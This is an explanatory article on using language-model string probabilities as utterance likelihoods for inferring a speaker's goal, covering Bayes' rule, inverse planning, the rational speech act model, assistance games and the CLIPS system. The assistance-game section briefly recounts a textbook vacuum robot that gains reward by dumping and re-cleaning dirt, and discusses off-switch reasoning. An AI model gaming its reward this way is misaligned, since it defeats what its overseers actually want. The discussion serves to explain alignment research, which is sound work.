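# Language Models as Likelihood Functions for What People Say: Inferring Goals from Instructions and Actions

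## Background: inferring a goal from what someone does and says

People leave a lot out when they ask for help. For example, someone with her arms full of boxes has just passed one door and is heading for another when she calls, "Can you hold that door?" Her words don't specify which door she means, but a bystander will nearly always hold the right one. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) starts from a request like this and examines how a machine assistant could do the same.

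One approach is to infer the speaker's goal. The machine keeps a list of goals the speaker may have and computes, for each, how probable it is that a person with that goal would have acted and spoken as the speaker did. Cognitive scientists have known for well over a decade how to compute this probability for actions. Words were harder, because a person can phrase one request in countless ways and nobody can write down a probability for each by hand. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, assigns a probability to any sentence, and in 2023 researchers began using these probabilities for what the speaker says.

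### Bayes' rule

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Write $g$ for a goal and $u$ for an utterance, meaning one stretch of speech or text such as a single instruction. Then

$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The prior, $P(g)$, is the probability of the goal before the person speaks. The utterance likelihood, $P(u \mid g)$, is the probability that a speaker with that goal would say these words. The posterior, $P(g \mid u)$, is the probability of the goal given those words. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over every goal on the list so that the posteriors add up to one.

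Suppose the woman with the boxes wants to go out by the door ahead (prior 0.3), go back through the one behind her (0.3), or put the boxes down where she stands (0.4). She would say exactly these words with probability 0.02 under either of the first two goals and 0.001 under the third. The posteriors are then about 48%, 48% and 3%, so the third goal is unlikely, but the first two are still equally probable. Now suppose she walks toward the door ahead, which she would do with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 under the three goals. Including these likelihoods changes the posteriors to about 89%, 10% and 1%, assuming that her words and steps are independent given her goal. Any exact sentence is improbable, but this doesn't affect the result because only the ratios between likelihoods matter. The posteriors would be the same if all three utterance likelihoods were a thousand times smaller.

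### Inverse planning

Inverse planning supplies the figures for her walking, so we don't have to guess them. It looks for the goal that would make the observed behaviour a sensible plan. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, tested people on small puzzles that illustrate this reasoning. In one, an obstacle course has gold and silver trophies behind a yellow door and a bronze trophy behind a red one. Each key opens only locks of its own colour. Alice picks up a red key. A program that can plan a route to each trophy finds that only the route to the bronze uses the red key, so she is probably after the bronze.

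Real people take detours and make mistakes, so the planner has to allow for some noise. The usual device is the Boltzmann policy, in which cheaper routes to the goal are exponentially more probable:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the world, $a$ is an action, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ when $a$ is the first step. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the lower-cost action. If the person chooses between two steps whose plans differ in cost by two units, they take the lower-cost step 88% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 55% with $\beta = 0.1$, and 50% with $\beta = 0$. (Some papers write a temperature $T$ in place of $1/\beta$.) The formula treats mistakes as random and less likely the more cost they add. It doesn't account for habit or a systematic misunderstanding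 of the map.

### The rational speech act model

People also talk for a purpose. The rational speech act model, developed by the cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Michael Frank, describes a speaker who chooses words for their effect on a listener, and a listener who interprets the words by reasoning about that choice. The model has three steps, in which $m$ stands for what the speaker wants to get across.

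$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto \mathrm{true}(u, m)\, P(m)$$

$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(m \mid u) - c(u)]\big)$$

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\, P(m)$$

The literal listener, $L_0$, rules out every meaning for which the utterance is false and keeps the prior over the rest. The speaker, $S_1$, prefers utterances that would lead $L_0$ to the intended meaning, with a penalty $c(u)$ for long or awkward ones. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of this preference, as $\beta$ does for actions. The pragmatic listener, $L_1$, applies Bayes' rule, using the speaker model as the utterance likelihood.

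The second line is the difficult one, because turning it into a probability requires summing over everything the speaker could have said. The modeler therefore has to list the possible utterances and give each a literal meaning. Psychologists can do this for an experiment with a few words and objects, but nobody can do it for English.

### What a language model adds

A language model already provides a probability distribution over sentences. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) formally defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols from a finite set, including the empty string. In current systems, the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model receives text as context, the distribution is over what follows that text.

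A chatbot's reply is a sample from a language model's distribution over text. The model can also compute the probability of a sentence that somebody has already spoken, given some context. If the context describes a goal $g$, or a plan that serves the goal, a researcher can treat the probability of the utterance $u$ as $P(u \mid g)$. This is an assumption, because the model has learned how text tends to continue, which may be related to how a person with that goal would phrase a request but is not the same thing.

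### Assistance games

A posterior over goals is useful to an assistant only if it changes what the assistant does. The usual formal setting for deciding how to act when the goal is uncertain is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a person (the principal) and a machine (the assistant). Both receive the same reward at every step, and a parameter $\theta$ determines what earns reward. The principal knows $\theta$, while the assistant starts with only a prior over its values and learns more by watching the principal act. If $\theta$ simply names a goal, the game reduces to the "hidden-goal" decision processes that Alan Fern and colleagues had studied earlier.

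Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the problem as a game because a person who knows that a learner is watching has reason to behave differently. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of recovering a reward function from someone's behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is the best way of getting the task done. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that interprets two staples as the choice of someone working alone learns only that $\theta$ is below one half and, if it began with a uniform prior, makes ninety staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, and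 the robot understands this to mean that the two are nearly equal in value, the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1, and could have given up even less by telling the robot in a sentence that the two were nearly equal in value.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, care about this set-up because the alternative is to write the objective down in advance, which people do badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They also recall a textbook example of a vacuum robot, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, that gets the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, the machine starts out unsure of the objective, so corrections give it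 information about what the objective is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how a robot can have reason to keep its off-switch working if it is uncertain what the human values and treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence. That decision suggests that the robot's current plan is bad by the human's values, which are the only standard the robot has. A robot that was already certain of the objective would learn nothing about it from the human's decision.

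*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if a person's values are incommensurable, the "true utility function" the assistant is trying to estimate does not exist. It adds that being unsure which function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. This seems a serious objection to inferring someone's values as a whole, but it has much less force against inferring a single goal, such as which door they want held open.

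*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's belief affects its behavior, so the principal's best move depends on that belief, while the assistant can interpret the move only by assuming something about how the principal chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that exact solutions are intractable in general and may also assume people have more strategic skill than they do. They therefore fix a model of how the principal plans, acts and speaks, which includes the utterance likelihood. The assistant then faces an ordinary problem of deciding under uncertainty, for which approximate methods exist.

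Handling many goals remains a concern because the sum in Bayes' rule runs over every possible goal. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier experiments used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas its own environment has about $10^{400}$.

### From word counts to language models

Researchers were multiplying a likelihood of words by a likelihood of actions long before large language models. *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) used a Boltzmann policy for the actions and a unigram or "bag-of-words" model for the words, which gives each word its own probability under each task and multiplies them without regard to order. The model was trained on six sentences, three for taking a star-shaped toy to a green room and three for just going to the green room. It correctly made "Go to green room"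 nearly 500 times more probable under the second task than under the first. But it also made "Go with the star to green" about 25 times more probable under the second task, because the word "go" outweighed all the others, and the agent went to the green room without the star.

The same circle of researchers then turned to machine translation. In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (2014), MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues wrote each task as a string in a small artificial language (roughly, "block in room, block is yellow, room is red"). They used IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model from the early 1990s, to compute the probability of an English command given that string, and then used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each task. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015), MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues transferred what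 their system had learned to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions. These models used more than word counts, but they still had to learn their vocabulary from commands paired with demonstrations or feedback in the domain at hand, so they could not interpret words missing from that training set.

Language models trained on web text removed that limit, though researchers first used them for knowledge about the world rather than for speech. In *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (2020), Lew, Tessler and colleagues placed calls to a language model inside a probabilistic program. Such a program makes random choices and can be run "backwards" from observed results to their likely causes. In their program, which described a shopping trip, the language model XLNet filled in the blank in "I went to the [?] store" and then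 proposed things to buy there, while a database supplied the prices. Given a bill of $500, the program could infer what kind of store it was. The paper reports preliminary evidence that the program's answers to such puzzles resembled the spread of human answers more closely than the answers of language models alone did.

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) generalised the idea. Any string in a probabilistic program can be a random variable with a language model as its distribution, and one can fix the observed strings and infer the rest. This position paper used no inference method more refined than generating samples and discarding those that did not fit the observed strings.

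In *LaMPP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a language model as the prior in Bayes' rule, rather than the likelihood. To label objects in photographs, they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, how plausible it was that a given room contained a given object, and combined the answers with evidence from an image classifier. The classifier alone had almost always mistaken shower curtains for window curtains. Adding the prior raised the score for shower curtains, which measures overlap with the correct region of the image, by about 19 points, and the average over all objects from 47.8 to 48.3. When the language model picked the labels itself from the classifier's output, the average fell to 37.5. This comparison is a fair argument for using the language model to supply one term in a calculation and having the rest of the program combine it with the evidence.

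Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) extended this work to speech in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. They credit the three papers just described and present their method as a successor to the 2015 robot system, with a language model replacing what they call a bag-of-words model. That label fits the 2012 work better; *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, a later paper on robot commands, describes the 2015 system as machine translation. For each goal a person might have, they computed a plan and used GPT-3 to estimate the probability of the person's instruction given that plan. They chose Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, because it seemed reasonably calibrated when scoring sentences and the task did not require a model that writes more fluently.

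*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the language model to translate sentences into probabilistic code, and the trophy puzzles about Alice come from a system built the same way. The sentences in those puzzles report facts about the course and what Alice did, and the language model is not used after it translates them. The likelihood approach treats a sentence as part of the person's behaviour, so their choice to say it is also evidence.

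Ying and colleagues modeled an onlooker watching a person and a robot work together, and the model's inferences closely matched those of human observers. The following year, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published CLIPS, a system in which the robot itself makes the same kind of inference and then decides how to help.

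## How a language model scores an utterance

Both systems compute the utterance likelihood the same way. The program writes a prompt that states one hypothesis about the speaker, appends the speaker's words, and looks up the language model's probability for those words given the prompt. It repeats this for each hypothesis. The model generates no text, because the speaker has already supplied the words.

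The prompts vary. In CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state the hypothesis as a short formal description of planned actions, preceded by a list of such descriptions paired with English sentences (18 pairs for a grid-world puzzle with keys and doors, 12 for a simulated household). *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain instruction "Role-play as a person who wants *g*", replacing *g* with each goal in turn.

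### String probability

At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that comes before. Let $x_g$ be the prompt for goal $g$, and let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the tokens of the utterance. The string probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens:

$$P_{\mathrm{LM}}(u \mid x_g) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\mathrm{LM}}(u_i \mid x_g, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

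In practice, programs add logarithms instead, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

$$\log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(u \mid x_g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(u_i \mid x_g, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

All the words are there from the start, so a single pass through the network yields every term in the sum.

The last token must mark the end of the utterance. Without that marker, the product is the probability that the speaker *begins* with these words, which includes speakers who go on to say "and open the door". CLIPS queries its language model through *GenGPT3.jl*, a software package from MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project that defines its distribution over strings ending in a stop sequence. According to the package's documentation, the log-probabilities are normalized only if the temperature, which controls how random the model's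 output is, is 1.

Suppose someone says "Can you hand me the red key?" and we have two hypotheses, that she wants a red key and that she wants a blue one. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Prompt: she wants a red key | Prompt: she wants a blue key |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| All other tokens, multiplied | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| Whole utterance | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Natural logarithm of the above | −4.6 | −9.2 |

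If the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the posterior for the red key is 99%. All the evidence comes from the word "red", since "Can you hand me the" is equally likely to begin a request for either key. A real model won't give the other tokens exactly the same probabilities under both prompts. If each of the eight others, counting the question mark and the end marker, were 5% more probable under the blue-key prompt because of some accident of phrasing, the likelihood ratio would shift toward the blue key by a factor of about 1.5. That has little effect on a ratio of 100, but it could determine which key comes out more probable if the speaker had said only "that key".

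### Why length cancels

As with the woman and the doors, only the ratio between the likelihoods matters. For two hypotheses, the posterior odds are the prior odds times this ratio, which is 100 in the key example. The hypotheses can also be about things other than goals, such as who is bluffing in a game. In the party game *Chameleon*, players give one-word clues to a secret word, and one player, who doesn't know the word, has to bluff. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) scores each clue under the assumption that a given player is the bluffer, and uses the logarithm of the ratio between two such scores as the evidence for one suspect over the other.

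Long sentences have lower string probabilities than short ones, but this needs no correction when there is only one utterance to explain, because every hypothesis is scored on the same tokens. The usual correction, dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, is meant for comparing different strings, such as the options in a multiple-choice test. In one experiment in *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) kept the string fixed and varied only the text before it. Raw and length-corrected scores gave identical accuracy for all eight models.

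However, dividing the log-probabilities by the number of tokens changes the posterior, even though it preserves the ranking. The example has nine tokens, so the ratio of 100 becomes its ninth root, about 1.67. The red key still ranks first, but its posterior falls from 99% to 63%. This does no harm in a program that only needs the top answer, but it would make an assistant that weighs its uncertainty before acting far too unsure.

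### Logits and normalization

Another mistake is to add up the wrong numbers. The network's immediate output for each token is a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$\log P(v) = z_v - \log \sum_{w} \exp(z_w)$$

The second term covers the whole vocabulary and differs between prompts, but a sum of logits leaves it out. For example, a vocabulary might contain only two words, "red" and "blue". Under the red-key prompt their logits are 5 and 2.8, which gives "red" a probability of 0.9. Under the blue-key prompt they are 6 and 10.7, which gives "red" a probability of 0.009. The logit of "red" is higher under the blue-key prompt, though its probability is about a hundred times lower. Ma and colleagues write that they compare "the sum of the logits", but they also call the score a log-likelihood, so they may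 well mean log-probabilities.

They then divide each score by its sum over the goals on their list $G$:

$$\tilde{P}(u \mid g) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{LM}}(u \mid x_g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} P_{\mathrm{LM}}(u \mid x_{g'})}$$

The denominator is the same for every goal, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and the posterior doesn't change. In the key example the scores become 0.990 and 0.0099, and their ratio is still 100. But $\tilde{P}$ is not a probability distribution over utterances, because its values for a single goal can sum to more than 1. If "Please pass me the red key" were also a hundred times more probable under the red-key prompt, it too would score 0.990, and the scores of these two sentences would sum to 1.98.

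The formula actually computes the posterior under a uniform prior. Its value for one goal therefore depends on which other goals are on the list, and the list in Ma and colleagues' dialogue system changes during the conversation. The formula also discards the absolute size of the scores, which would show whether the utterance was improbable under every goal.

### Scoring the words or asking for the goal

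It would be simpler to put the utterance in the prompt and ask for the goal. The language model would then give $P(g \mid u)$ without Bayes' rule. Another method is to ask the model whether the utterance is plausible given a goal. Researchers who classify text have compared prediction in both directions for years, calling a model "direct" or "discriminative" if it predicts the label from the text, and "channel" or "generative" if it predicts the text from the label. The term "channel" comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication over noisy channels, by way of machine translation.

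Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, tested the direct and channel methods on eleven datasets with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Given the film review "A three-hour cinema master class", the direct method compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" after the review. The channel method compares the probability of the review after each verdict. They repeated the test with four wordings of the labels and, where the prompt contained examples, with five random samples of 16 examples. Each cell of this table gives the average and then the worst accuracy across these runs, in percent, averaged over the datasets.

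| Prompt | Direct | Direct, corrected | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 43.5 / 34.9 | 50.5 / 43.6 | 52.0 / 47.0 |
| 16 examples in one prompt | 38.5 / 29.1 | 48.8 / 36.9 | 58.9 / 50.8 |
| 16 examples, one per prompt | 41.4 / 31.4 | 55.8 / 43.6 | 57.3 / 49.8 |

The corrected version divides a label's probability by its probability after an empty input. The channel method beats the corrected version in every row, and by more in the worst case than on average, so much of its advantage comes from being less sensitive to the choice of wording and examples.

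Min and colleagues also ran a test in which they left one label out of the training examples. This seems closer to the position of an assistant, whose user may want something that none of its examples covered. On three datasets with two labels, positive and negative, the direct methods they trained never predicted the missing label, so they scored about 50%, which is chance. The channel method scored between 81% and 86%. With the full training sets, though, the direct methods did better than the channel method.

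*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in classifiers trained from scratch on nine text datasets. Among the largest models, which had 12 layers, the generative ones did better with little data, but their lead shrank as the data grew. The generative model that reads left to right, as GPT-style models do, was more sensitive to missing tokens than the discriminative model. Its score fell by 10% when about 38% of the tokens were missing, while the discriminative model's score fell that much when 51% were missing. The left-to-right model also needs one pass per label, but these passes can run in parallel, just as CLIPS scores an utterance against all its candidate descriptions in one batch.

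Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, studied what happens when a correlation in the training data breaks down. They argue that a discriminative model can stop learning once a few features are enough to predict the label, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole input. On their one text dataset, a collection of online comments, the generative model scored 61.4% on the worst-affected group of examples, compared with 58.1% for the best discriminative model. On comments like those in the training set, it scored 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary discriminative training. This loss was much larger than the three-point gain, although the generative approach compared far more favorably on the image datasets. Each classifier learned only from the dataset it was tested on, so the results are indirect evidence about a large language model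 with a prompt.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires. In one of their examples, the hypotheses are that someone's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." They computed the likelihood ratio from the string probability of the remark after each name, and separately used the same models to measure how far the remark shifted the odds between the names. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio should equal the factor by which the odds shifted.

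Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the likelihood ratio and the shift in the odds (on a log scale) was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. The shifts were also smaller than the likelihood ratios imply, with slopes between 0.30 and 0.48, while consistency requires a slope of 1. At a slope of 0.48, a likelihood ratio of 100 corresponds to only a ninefold shift in the odds. The direct answers may shift too little, or the likelihoods may be too extreme, and finding out which requires testing their calibration against what people actually say.

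Stated estimates are also inconsistent with each other. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the posteriors that people and language models report with the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods, and finds significant differences for every group.

Such failures used to be a good argument for doing the arithmetic outside the model, but they are now a much weaker one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) confirms that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. With reasoning, however, current models computed the correct posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. With code execution, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. The main test was an invented world of proteins, in which the designers had fixed the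 probability of each measurement for each class of protein.

No one specifies $P(u \mid g)$ for human speech, so even a model that does the arithmetic perfectly has to get it from somewhere. Asking the model for $P(g \mid u)$ also brings in the prior over goals that it learned from its training text. A program that multiplies in evidence from the speaker's actions, or uses its own prior, would have to estimate that hidden prior and divide it out.

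### Paraphrases

A language model spreads its probability over strings, so different strings with the same meaning compete for probability. Holtzman and colleagues called this problem surface form competition. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't among the options, so "Puddle" can score highest. In another, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher when the right answer is written "U.S. of A."

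*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) formally defines the amount of competition as the total probability of each option's synonyms, excluding the option as written, summed over all the options. Competition can't change the model's choice if the probability left for unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For instance, if these have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, at most 0.2 is left, so the second option would reach only 0.4 even if all of the remainder belonged to its synonyms.

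Scoring $P(u \mid g)$ avoids competition between options, because the string being scored is the same for every goal. Holtzman and colleagues show this by reversing questions about cause and effect. When GPT-3 scores continuations of "The bar closed because", "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" get log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, though they mean nearly the same. When the answer comes first and the model scores "the bar closed" after it, that string gets about −12 with either answer. Reversing the questions did not consistently improve accuracy, perhaps because the reversed sentences sound less natural. Raw probability did better on the reversed questions for four of the eight models, worse for three and the same for one.

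Their remedy for the original questions is to divide each answer's probability by its probability in a neutral context, which is the idea behind the corrected column in the table above. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The best-known correction to the direct method ranks the answers in the same order as the likelihood would, because $P(x)$ is the same for every answer.

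Paraphrases can still distort a likelihood if they take a larger share of the probability under one hypothesis than under another. If the prompt for the first goal says that the speaker wants the "crimson" key, the model might split the 0.9 that went to "red" into 0.6 for "crimson" and 0.3 for "red". The speaker said "red", so the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 33 and the posterior from 99% to 97%, only because the programmer chose an unusual word. Describing every hypothesis in the words that speakers normally use should help. Averaging over several versions of the prompt is another option, and probcomp's package has a function for it.

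### Tokenization

The same string can also correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. A model's vocabulary might contain "red" as well as "r" and "ed", so the model could produce the word either way. The exact probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it. Programs normally score only the sequence that the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) produces, which gives a lower bound. The missing part should usually be small, because models train on text cut up in this standard way. If it is the same fraction of the total under every hypothesis, it cancels when the hypotheses are compared.

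Scoring only the first token of an utterance can lead a program to choose the wrong one. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) uses Llama models to choose between the labels "SUPPORTS", which the tokenizer splits into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and "REFUTES", which it splits into "REF" and "UTES". In rare cases, the most probable first token belongs to the label that is less probable as a whole, so the program has to add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each label.

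The spacing between the prompt and the utterance can also affect the score. In the tokenizer that probcomp uses, the token for a word inside a sentence normally includes the space before it, so " red" is a single token. If the prompt ends with a space and the utterance starts without one, the first word becomes a token that rarely follows a space in training text, and its probability may be far too low. Ending every prompt exactly the same way makes such an error more likely to cancel when scores are compared across prompts.

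## From goal to sentence: the plan and the command in between

Someone in a maze wants a yellow gem behind a red door. Without mentioning the gem, she asks the robot helping her, "Can you hand me the red key?" To score how likely her words are, a program could put in the prompt either her goal (she wants the yellow gem) or a plan for reaching it (the robot brings her the red key and she unlocks the door). CLIPS uses the plan, but first shortens it to a command, a brief formal description of the steps she might mention.

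### Why condition on a plan

People who work alongside a helper often ask for steps, and Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when it makes sense to do so. In their model, an expert advises someone who is picking mushrooms. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of a feature, such as "blue is worth −2". The listener will make $H$ choices, and the speaker can see only the first patch of mushrooms. The value of an utterance is therefore a weighted average of how much it helps now and how much it helps in later patches:

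$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

An instruction can lead the listener to the best mushroom in view, but it doesn't help when a later patch lacks that mushroom. Sumers and colleagues simulated speakers in all 84 possible starting patches. At short horizons, a speaker limited to instructions earned the listener the highest possible average reward, 1.75. At longer horizons, a speaker limited to descriptions did better. The speaker model also predicted what people said in an experiment.

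The woman in the maze is watching the robot and wants one thing done now, so she has good reason to ask for a step. Someone who leaves a robot alone for the afternoon has more reason to describe what she likes, which makes her words harder to predict from a plan.

Conditioning on a plan also means that the language model doesn't have to do the planning. The words "yellow gem" don't by themselves make a request for a red key more probable, because the connection between the two depends on the map. A planner can find that connection by searching for a route.

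Language models can now plan, so researchers can no longer justify this division of labor by saying that they cannot. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning tasks, some of which needed hundreds of steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner and none for GPT-3.5.

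There are still good reasons to use a separate planner. Gemini wrote out long chains of reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, whereas a string probability comes from a single pass over the text. A program could have the model write out a plan before scoring the utterance, but it would then be conditioning on a plan anyway, and one that took a lot of computation to produce. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. Inverse planning also needs more than one valid plan, because the Boltzmann policy compares the costs of all the possible next steps. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

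Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models connect goals and plans by themselves. They gave each model the rules of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, and asked it to score the goals. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those with the top score. When given every action, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was correct on 78.5% of the problems and GPT-4o on 44.8%. A conventional method, which counts how many of the actions required by each goal have already happened, was correct on 98.8%. In the domain with the longest plans, about 52 actions on average, GPT-5.4 fell to 53.6%. Not all language models had this difficulty, since GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, reached 96.9% over all the problems. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation,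 which may have reduced some models' accuracy.

### From the plan to a command

CLIPS begins by planning for the person and the robot together. For each goal, it computes a joint Boltzmann policy, which assigns probabilities to their next actions, assuming both are pursuing that goal. Ying and colleagues, who used the same approach in 2023, point out that it is odd, because a robot that already shared the plan wouldn't need to be told about it. They accept this because modeling what the person thinks the robot thinks about the person's goal quickly becomes complicated.

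The best joint plan depends on how costly each action is to the person and to the robot. In the maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use four cost functions and treat them as equally probable at the start. Under all four, picking something up costs the person 5 and the robot 1, and waiting costs 0.6. The functions differ in whether the person's other actions cost 1 or 2, and in whether unlocking a door costs the robot 1 or 5. The experiments had four possible gems, so there are sixteen combinations of goal and cost function to plan for. Unequal costs allow for a person who would rather the robot did the fetching. If every action cost both of them the same, her request for a key that she could have picked up sooner herself would look like a mistake whatever her goal was.

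The program then follows the policy for a fixed number of steps to get a list of planned actions. Most of these are single steps across the grid, which people rarely mention. The program keeps only the kinds of action that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues marked as salient, meaning likely to come up in conversation. In the maze, these are picking up a key, handing it over and unlocking a door, along with the colors of the keys and doors. In VirtualHome, the simulated household, the salient action is grabbing an item, along with the item's type. The researchers chose these lists by hand, and their published code has a separate utterance model for each setting.

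There may still be too many salient actions for one sentence, so the model assumes that the speaker mentions a random subset of at most $K$ of them, where $K$ is 3 in the maze and 4 in the household. This limit serves roughly the same purpose as the cost term $c(u)$ in the rational speech act model, since it rules out very long requests. The random choice allows for people who mention only part of what they need, such as someone who asks for a red key when she also needs a blue one.

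The program also discards some subsets as unlikely commands. In the maze, it drops any command that has more than two kinds of action, contains only the speaker's own actions, or spells out dependent steps, such as picking up a key and then handing it over. In the household, it drops every command that includes an action by the speaker, because none of the test instructions there mentioned one.

A planner needs a name for each object, such as "key2", but people say "the red key". So the program replaces each name with a variable of the right type and attaches the description to it. It also replaces "human" and "robot" with "me" and "you", and removes any duplicates that result. The table shows an example plan at each of these stages. The goal is a green gem, which requires a red key and an open blue door.

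| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned actions | The robot walks to key2, picks it up, walks back, hands it to her and unlocks door1. She unlocks door3 with key2 and walks to the gem. |
| Salient actions | The robot picks up key2, hands it to her and unlocks door1. She unlocks door3. |
| One possible subset | The robot hands her key2. |
| Command | `(handover you me ?key) where (iscolor ?key red)` |
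| Possible wording | "Can you hand me the red key?" |

If the maze has three red keys, a plan to hand over any one of them produces the same command. The language model therefore can't show which key she means, so CLIPS has to infer it by comparing plans.

In the last stage, the language model scores the woman's words given the command and the example pairs in the prompt. These examples cover announcements as well as requests. One pair matches a command to hand over a blue key with "Hand me the blue key." In another, the command is for the speaker to pick up a blue key while the listener unlocks a green door, and the English is "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?"

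### Adding up the commands

The assistant hears the words but never sees the command behind them. It therefore has to consider every command that the plan could have produced. If $\pi$ is the joint policy and $c$ is a command, the utterance likelihood is

$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \pi)$$

The language model supplies $P(u \mid c)$, and the planning and selection steps supply the other factor, $P(c \mid \pi)$, which is the probability that a speaker with this plan would choose to convey this command. The goal affects the words only through the plan.

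Here is an illustration with invented figures. There are three gems. The yellow gem requires only that the robot hand over the red key, and the blue gem only that it hand over the blue key. The green gem requires the robot to hand over the red key and unlock the blue door. To keep the sums short, these are the only salient actions. The woman says, "Can you hand me the red key?", and the language model gives her words these probabilities:

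| Command | $P(u \mid c)$ |
|---|---|
| Hand over red key | 0.010 |
| Hand over red key and unlock blue door | 0.001 |
| Unlock blue door | 0.00001 |
| Hand over blue key | 0.0001 |

The yellow gem allows only one command, so its likelihood is 0.010. The blue gem's is 0.0001 for the same reason. The green gem allows three: she could mention the key, the door or both. If these are equally likely, then

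$$P(u \mid \pi_{\text{green}}) = \frac{0.010 + 0.001 + 0.00001}{3} \approx 0.00367$$

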